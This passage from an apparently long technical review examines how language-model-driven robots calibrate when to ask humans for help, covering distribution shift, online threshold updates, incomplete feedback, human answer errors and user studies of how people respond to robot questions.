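Rahaman and colleagues used the second kind of bound for a simulated car in a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. They first reduced the shift by using a generative model, trained on several kinds of traffic, to produce artificial calibration data matched to the sideways movement that the car observed in the other agents. The robust threshold then had to cover only the remaining difference between the artificial and real data, which they estimated from test data.

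In ten environments, including five that the generative model had not been trained on, both robust versions met the 90% target and almost always avoided unsafe distances. A threshold from a single fixed environment led to frequent violations when the car planned its whole route at the start. When the car replanned at every step, it had fewer collisions, even where coverage was poor. A robot that corrects itself can therefore look safe even when its stated guarantee is false, so a record without accidents is weak evidence of coverage.

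This approach requires the robot to observe a quantity that describes the shift, such as traffic density. Finding one for a household's habits of speech would be harder. The method also doesn't cover people who change their behaviour in response to the robot, a case that Rahaman and colleagues leave for future work.

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) describe a case where the assumption of a bounded shift failed. Their monitor predicts five steps ahead whether a simulated car will come too close to an obstacle. They calibrated it under normal conditions, then removed some of a small car's 21 laser distance readings or added noise to them. In a second simulation, they increased the number of other cars on a race track from one to as many as five.

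The target miss rate was 10%. Allowing for a shift of 0.08 under the total variation bound means calibrating to a 2% miss rate, which takes at least 49 calibration cases instead of 9. An allowance of 0.10 or more is impossible because the threshold would have to cover every possible score. The researchers used the largest allowances that their calibration sets permitted, 0.08 for the small car and 0.03 for the race car. Coverage fell below 90%. The estimated shift exceeded 0.10 in every changed setting, so a larger calibration set could not have guaranteed 90% coverage.

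### Updating the threshold after each error

An online method makes no assumption about the size of the shift. Gibbs and Candès proposed it in 2021, and Lin and colleagues used it in their monitor. The software keeps a working error level a_t, computes the threshold for that level, and adjusts it after every case:

a_{t+1} = a_t + γ(ε − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't. With a target of ε = 0.10 and a step size of γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working level by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, and the level is stable only when one case in ten is a miss. If a shift makes misses more frequent, the level keeps falling and the sets grow until the balance returns.

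After T cases, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(a_1, 1 − a_1) + γ)/(Tγ),

whatever the data look like. With the values above and a starting level of 0.10, this is 181/T. After 400 cases the limit is 45 percentage points, which says almost nothing. Getting it down to 5 points takes 3,620 cases, or about six months for a robot that makes 20 decisions a day. A step size ten times larger shortens this to 380 cases, but then a single miss lowers the working level from 10% to 5.5%, so the robot's caution would swing widely.

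The limit is a worst case, and the rate may settle sooner. But the limit describes only an average over time, so a robot could miss many times in its first week in a new home and offset those misses later by asking needless questions.

Lin and colleagues' car makes many decisions per run, so the average settles faster. Online coverage stayed within the theoretical limits in both simulations, but the monitor didn't always catch the dangerous moments. The table shows the share of violations it flagged and the share of its alarms that were right. For the last column, the researchers also retrained the predictor on its own large errors.

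| Change | Fixed threshold | Online threshold | Online, retrained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser readings missing | 56% / 85% | 56% / 92% | 94% / 76% |
| Strong sensor noise | 90% / 79% | 96% / 61% | 98% / 79% |
| Up to five other cars | 90% / 67% | 97% / 54% | 98% / 59% |

With five readings missing, updating the threshold didn't raise the share of violations flagged. Retraining the predictor did, but it also produced more false alarms. The guarantee permits a 10% miss rate, and those misses can occur just before a collision.

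The robust method flagged fewer violations than the fixed threshold in all three settings (45%, 63% and 77%), although a wider margin computed from the same data should trigger at least as many alarms. The two implementations must have differed in some other way, so these figures are weak evidence about robust conformal prediction itself.

### Recalibrating on new data

Collecting labelled cases in the new conditions and computing a new threshold from them restores the original guarantee, provided the conditions then stay the same. This works for every kind of change, including a new user, and requires no estimate of the shift. Any change to the robot requires repeating the process, so R2-VLA needs new calibration tasks after every change to its memory.

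A small calibration set makes the robot's true coverage unreliable. With 50 cases and a 90% target, about one calibration set in a hundred gives true coverage of 78% or less. A new user might put up with 50 questions about what they meant, but answering 400 would take hours.

It makes sense to recalibrate for a new language model before the robot starts using it. A designer who relies on a hosted model therefore needs a fixed version, or at least advance notice of changes.

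### When the robot hears only some of the answers

The online rule requires e_t after every decision, but a robot that asks for help finds out the right answer mainly when it asks. If it acts alone and nobody objects, it can't tell whether it did the right thing or the person hasn't yet noticed the mistake. The missing values are concentrated in the cases of overstepping that the threshold is meant to prevent. A monitor that predicts distances avoids this problem because it can measure the actual distance a moment later, whether or not it raised an alarm.

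Suppose a robot with a target miss rate of 10% handles 1,000 tasks in a new home. It asks for help in 600 and finds that the right option was missing from its prediction set in 30 of them. It acts alone in the other 400 and is wrong in 100. The true miss rate is 13%, so the robot should become more cautious. But the miss rate among the tasks where it asked is 5%, and an update based on those answers makes the sets smaller. The robot then asks less and learns less about its mistakes. Counting the 400 tasks it did alone as successes makes this worse, because the apparent miss rate drops to 3%.

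Zhao, Simmons and colleagues address the problem in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) for robots that learn from an expert who gives feedback only occasionally. Their method updates the threshold online, accounting for how likely the robot was to receive feedback at each moment. In simulation and on a real arm, when the expert began to do the task differently, the robot's measured uncertainty rose and it asked for more help than it did with earlier methods.

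Random checks show why the probability of feedback matters. The robot in the example could ask about a random 5% of the tasks in which it would otherwise act alone. That adds 20 questions to the 600, and about five should reveal a mistake. Each checked task represents 20 tasks, so the estimate is 30 + 5 × 20 = 130 misses in 1,000 tasks, which matches the true rate.

The estimate is noisy, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points in this example, and the noise also affects the online rule. If a checked case counts 20 times, a single miss lowers the working error level by 20 × 0.0045, or 9 percentage points, from 10% to 1%. A smaller step size prevents such jumps but makes the robot slower to adapt. Every check is also a question the robot would not have asked under its own rule, so the person may feel that the robot asks too often.

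People also correct robots without being asked, which gives the robots information without additional questions. But the robot doesn't know how likely people were to correct a given mistake. Someone who sees it pick up the wrong mug will probably say so, whereas a jar put in the wrong cupboard may go unnoticed for weeks. Without that probability, the robot can't tell how many mistakes went unreported for each one corrected.

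## Studies of the people who answer

KnowNo's proof assumes that a person will pick the right option if it is in the prediction set. To do so, the person has to be present, understand the question and know the answer. Otherwise, the robot and the person together can miss their target success rate even though the robot's sets have the promised coverage.

### What wrong answers do to the guarantee

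In a task with one decision, the team can fail in two ways. The set may lack the right option, which calibration limits to a share ε of tasks, or the robot may ask and the person may pick a wrong option. If the robot asks in a share h of tasks and people answer a share e of its questions wrongly, then

failure rate ≤ ε + h × e.

If the error level is 15%, the robot asks questions in 67% of tasks, and 5% of the answers are wrong, the limit is 0.15 + 0.67 × 0.05, or about 18%.

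A designer can allow for wrong answers by calibrating more strictly. If people answer wrongly 5% of the time, an error level of 10% keeps total failures at or below 15%, even if the robot asks in every task. Stricter calibration produces larger sets and more questions, and it stops working if people make too many mistakes. If they answer wrongly 15% of the time, a robot that always asks can fail in 15% of tasks even if its sets always contain a correct option.

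In longer tasks, h becomes the average number of questions per task. In the simulated buildings of Feliren and colleagues, a robot that asked whenever its set had several options would ask about four questions on a route with six decisions. If 5% of the answers were wrong, about 19% of such routes would have at least one wrong instruction. The robot achieved its 98.8% success rate with a simulated helper that knew the goal and the complete map and never made a mistake.

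Needless questions also become riskier when people make mistakes. If the robot's first choice was already right, a wrong answer turns a success into a failure. In KnowNo's kitchen test, the 25-point gain in correct plans from asking would disappear if people answered 37% to 46% of the questions wrongly, depending on how many of the correct plans came from tasks with a question.

### Whether prediction sets help people choose

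People may choose better from a short list than without one. To find out, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised experiment with 450 paid participants, whose main comparisons they had registered in advance. Each participant did one of three labelling tasks:

- name an object in a photograph taken from an odd angle and shown for 0.22 seconds (20 labels);
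- name the emotion in a Reddit comment (10 labels);
- say what kind of thing a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to (20 labels).

In each task, a third of the participants had no help, a third saw a model's three most likely labels, and a third saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list, told participants the coverage, and let them choose labels outside the list. This design separates the benefit of seeing suggestions from the benefit of a list whose length reflects the model's uncertainty.

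The effect sizes in the table are differences in average accuracy divided by the typical spread among participants. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Task | Coverage of the sets | Average set size | Gain over no help | Gain over three fixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 92% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 98% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

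All six gains were statistically significant. Conformal sets made people faster in the task with names, but people without help were the fastest at judging emotions.

These results support the use of prediction sets in general, but they are weaker evidence that the sets help people answer a robot's questions. The sets improved accuracy most when they contained a single label. A robot following KnowNo's rule acts on a single-label set without asking for help, so people see only the longer sets, with which participants were less accurate.

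Participants also had to work out a fact, whereas someone who asks a robot for "the bowl" usually knows which one they meant. Their answers about intentions should therefore be more reliable than the participants' labels. Questions about facts are closer to the experiment, in which participants with conformal sets did worse than the model's first guess. They picked the right emotion only 59.1% of the time, while the model's first guess was right 67.2% of the time. The right emotion was in the set about 92% of the time, so participants chose wrongly in more than a third of the cases where it was available. If a robot is unsure whether a bowl is metal, its owner may be no better than the robot at judging from a photograph.

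A model's mistakes can mislead the person too. When the model was poor at recognising a kind of object, such as bandages or batteries, participants who saw its prediction sets tended to do worse than those without help.

Participants relied on the conformal sets about as much as they should have, choosing a label from the set in 95%, 92% and 99% of cases, close to the stated coverage. Stated coverage is an average over all sets, so long sets can contain the right answer less often than it suggests. Suppose a robot with 85% coverage asks for help in 67 of 100 tasks, and all 15 sets that omit the right option are among those 67. The right option is then on the list in 52 of 67 questions, or 78%. An owner who sees "85%" next to each list would trust it too much.

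### Whether people understand the request

People can know their own kitchen well and still not understand a robot's request for help. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a browser game with 240 people. Of these, 62 wrote requests on behalf of a robot, and the other 178 tried to act on them without being able to ask what they meant. The helpers drove a robot to a goal, connected two of its parts, fetched an object from another room, or found the robot and then repaired it.

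Some helpers also saw reference information, such as labels on the robot's parts. They succeeded in 76.2% of trials, compared with 47.9% for helpers without it. This comparison exaggerates the effect because the two groups didn't always receive the same requests. For the 321 requests that reached both groups, the rates were 76.9% and 60.1%. The difference was significant in most of the researchers' tests, but not when they compared each helper's overall success rate (p = 0.076).

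Wording mattered most in the repair task, where the parts had invented names such as "Vornak".

| What the request gave | Success with part labels | Success without part labels |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Names and appearance | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Appearance only | 85.7% | 68.8% |

The writers chose their own wording, so other differences between requests may explain part of this pattern. Still, people can identify an unlabelled part from a description like "the blue round one", but not from an unfamiliar name. The same problem arises when a planner takes the names of its options from an object detector. If the robot asks about "container 2", its owner may have to guess which container that is.

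Language models wrote requests that were about as usable as people's. Ekpo and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 write 24 requests and tested them on 70 helpers. Helpers with reference information succeeded in 73.9% of trials, and helpers without it succeeded in 57.5%. The 57.5% is well above the 47.9% for all human-written requests but slightly below the 60.1% for the human-written requests that reached both groups, so the results don't show that models write better requests than people.

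The researchers also tested two rules for choosing among the human-written requests. One picked the request with the most task information, and the other used a model of how likely an average helper was to succeed. Switching from the first rule to the second raised success from 25% to 62.5% among helpers without reference information but lowered it from 87.5% to 62.5% among those with it. Each rule picked only eight requests, so these differences amount to three and two requests. They still illustrate why a robot might word a question differently for a visitor than for its owner.

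Among participants in this game who reported a field, 65% worked in or studied computing, engineering or robotics, so the group was not typical of a household. However, an owner could ask the robot to explain itself, which the game did not allow. The helpers' task was also harder than picking an option from a list, so their failure rates are not estimates of e in the formula above.

### Putting human error into the calibration

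The error level ε that gives the best prediction sets may not lead to the best decisions. A low ε produces large sets, from which people choose less accurately, while a high ε leaves out the right option more often. Suppose people answer 3% of questions wrongly when ε is 15%, but 15% when ε is 5%. If the robot asks every time, total failures can reach 18% at the higher ε and 20% at the lower one.

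According to Cresswell and colleagues, Straitouri and colleagues (2023) built this trade-off into the calibration. Their method restricts an expert to the options in the prediction set and searches for the error level at which the expert is most accurate. They tested it on simulated experts. A later study by Straitouri and Rodriguez used real people, but compared only those who had to choose from the set with those who could ignore it. Babbar and colleagues (2022) instead trained a system to hand over cases when it predicted that a particular expert would do better than the model.

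Learn-then-Test could certify the robot and the person together. The designer would have real people answer the robot's questions during calibration and count every failed task, whether the robot or the person caused it. With 400 tasks and KnowNo's kitchen help rate, this would take about 268 human answers for each threshold. These people would also have to resemble the eventual users in knowledge and attention. A volunteer who answers carefully for an hour may not represent an owner who has answered questions for months.

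Calibration can also adapt to the person over time, as in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*. However, the threshold should change when the person's preferences change but not when they misspeak, and a robot that hears only the answer can't easily tell which happened.

A robot can also treat an answer as evidence about what the person wants. Suppose it is 97% sure that its owner means the plastic bowl, people misspeak in 5% of answers, and the owner says "the metal one". The probability that the owner means plastic but says metal is 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.0485, and the probability that the owner means metal and says so is 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0285. There is still a 63% chance that the owner means plastic, so the robot has good reason to check again. If it had been only 90% sure at first, there would be a 68% chance that the owner means metal.

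Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, proved that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. The robot needs a good model of the person, because it performs worse if it misjudges how often people make mistakes or what they care about. The researchers suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience. Horter, in *Why We Need Fallible Humans in AI Alignment*, describes a milder version in which the robot checks with the user when it suspects an error, such as an order to load dishes that aren't dishwasher-safe, which avoids overruling the user but means asking them another question.

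### How people respond to being asked

A household robot that receives 20 instructions a day and asks for help with 67% of them would ask about 13 questions a day. Whether people would put up with this depends on what the questions are about and how much work they take to answer.

In Ekpo and colleagues' game, helpers rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about effort, frustration and similar demands. The average score was 37.7 with reference information and 47.4 without it. Helpers also reported less workload when they found a request clearer (correlations of −0.60 and −0.68). A robot can therefore probably reduce helpers' workload by asking clearer questions as well as fewer. The scores don't measure the annoyance of being interrupted, because helpers had nothing else to do.

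People in laboratories are very willing to help robots. In *Help, Anyone?* (2016), all 38 participants helped a robot through repeated failures. One pair at first gave no help despite several requests and called the experimenter back into the room, but they helped every time after the experimenter told them to follow the robot's instructions. Owners at home have no experimenter to encourage them, so this result is more like an upper limit on their patience.

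Asking for help might also make a robot seem less capable. *VADER* (2024) compared a robot that asked for help with one that didn't. Participants felt able to help when the robot asked, but this doesn't show that they preferred it. In *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016), people who saw a robot state its limitations were slightly more willing to use it than people who saw neutral statements (average ratings of 4.57 and 4.26). Admitting a limitation is only part of asking for help, though, and takes no effort from the listener.

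Studies of preferences agree more clearly that people want a say when the stakes are high. In the interviews for *REX* (2024), participants wanted the robot to notify them of safety risks and let them decide what to do next, but to handle minor problems itself. One participant put safety ahead of efficiency, saying "Better safe than sorry." In the survey *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), respondents also wanted more involvement in tasks they considered riskier, though risk alone didn't explain which kind of robot they preferred. Leusmann, Schömbs and colleagues (2026) make the same recommendation in the title of *If It's Safe, Don't Ask* and link it to lower frustration.

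Expected-cost rules follow this preference better than a single conformal threshold does. They could follow it more closely by also lowering the penalty for asking when safety is at stake. Derner's matrix assigns the same penalty to every needless question about a clear instruction, whether it concerns a mug or a stove.

There is less evidence on how people rank asking, trying and refusing. Derner cites a 2026 user study by Horter and colleagues, who found that people prefer a robot that tries something to one that refuses. This fits his choice to penalize refusing a clear instruction four times as heavily as asking about it. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 54 participants with an average age of 22 rated written scenes in which a robot responded to an unsafe instruction by complying, refusing out of concern for people, or refusing and proposing a safer alternative. None of the scenes had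 the robot ask a clarifying question, so the study can't show whether people would prefer that to a refusal.

### Approving without looking

People who receive many false alarms tend to stop checking them. In their review of automation, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) identified frequent false alarms as a common reason people neglect automated systems. The problem is hard to avoid when real trouble is rare, because most alarms will then be false even if the detector is accurate. Feliren and colleagues cite this review and another by Lee and See (2004) in arguing that warnings should encourage neither blind trust nor constant intervention.

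A robot's owner can most easily ignore a question by accepting the first option. KnowNo lists options in order of confidence, so the first is often right, and an owner who notices this may stop reading the rest. If the owner always accepts the first option, the robot does what it would have done without asking. In the kitchen test, this would cancel the gain from asking, but the robot would interrupt the owner just as often. Coverage would stay at its target, so the calibration software would show no problem.

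Shuffling the options would make this habit less rewarding, but KnowNo's proof relies on the order of the list when several options are acceptable. Asking fewer needless questions avoids that problem and would give owners more reason to keep reading the questions. In Liang and colleagues' tests, introspective planning rarely led to questions about clear instructions.

The experiments above can't show whether people develop this habit with robots. Half of the helpers in Ekpo and colleagues' game finished within 11.3 minutes. Cresswell and colleagues' participants made 50 or 100 decisions, but they earned more for accuracy and saw the right answer after each one, which would discourage careless approval. A direct test would have people answer a robot's questions for several weeks, with a wrong option occasionally placed first, and count how often they notice the error.

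### Spoken answers and physical takeovers

Operating a robot takes a person far more time than answering with a word, but both requests add equally to the help rate. In Ekpo and colleagues' driving task, people used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot to a hidden goal. With human-written requests, helpers who didn't know what the keys did succeeded only about half the time and took a median of 152 seconds, including failed attempts. If saying "the plastic one" takes five seconds, someone could answer 30 such questions in that time.

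Controlling a real arm would probably be harder to learn than four tasks in a browser, and a person who takes over can also cause an accident. The designer of an expected-cost rule should therefore assign separate losses to spoken answers and takeovers. Suppose a mistake wastes 100 seconds of work, a spoken answer takes 5 seconds and a takeover takes 150. If the help always worked, the robot should ask for an answer when its risk of a mistake exceeds 5%, but it should never request a takeover, because that would take longer than fixing the mistake. If the mistake could injure someone, the loss would be much greater and a takeover could be worthwhile.

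Some failures require more than a spoken answer. Telling a robot which hole to use for a table leg doesn't help if the robot lacks the skill to fit the leg in. The help rates of language planners leave out requests that arise when a movement fails, so they can't predict how much work a complete robot will create.

### Help outside the laboratory

A robot in daily use may ask for help when nobody is there to answer. Waiting is usually safer than guessing, but it leaves the task unfinished. Suppose the robot asks in 67% of tasks, 10% of its questions go unanswered and 5% of the answers are wrong. Unanswered questions stall up to 6.7 of every 100 tasks, and wrong answers spoil up to 3. With a 15% error level as well, the share of tasks left uncompleted could reach almost 25%.

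The help rates of KnowNo, RCIP and UPS come from experiments in which a person or a simulator was available to answer, so they don't reflect this problem. A company's records of how often its robots call for help would be more realistic, but they would be relevant to calibrated deferral only if they also included the reason for each call. A robot may call because its confidence fell below a calibrated threshold, because a fixed rule requires permission, or because a wheel is stuck.

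In public places, strangers could answer instead. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) reports a field study of how bystanders engage with an urban robot's uncertainty, and proposes designs to encourage them to help. Ekpo and colleagues also cite work by Yu and colleagues, who compared verbal, emotional and playful requests from robots in public and found that the style affected people's willingness to help. A bystander can tell a robot whether a path is blocked, but not which of two bowls its owner meant. The calibration examples would also have to include strangers' answers, which may be less reliable than those of people who know the robot.

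Remote staff could answer at any hour, but they would have to see into the home. Some respondents in *Preserving Sense of Agency* objected that a stranger might see their packages, their address or other sensitive information. Others ranked a robot with a remote operator first for low-risk tasks, because they wanted a human involved without having to do the work themselves. Remote staff also don't know what the owner meant by an instruction, so they are better suited to helping with failed grasps and blocked paths than with ambiguous requests.
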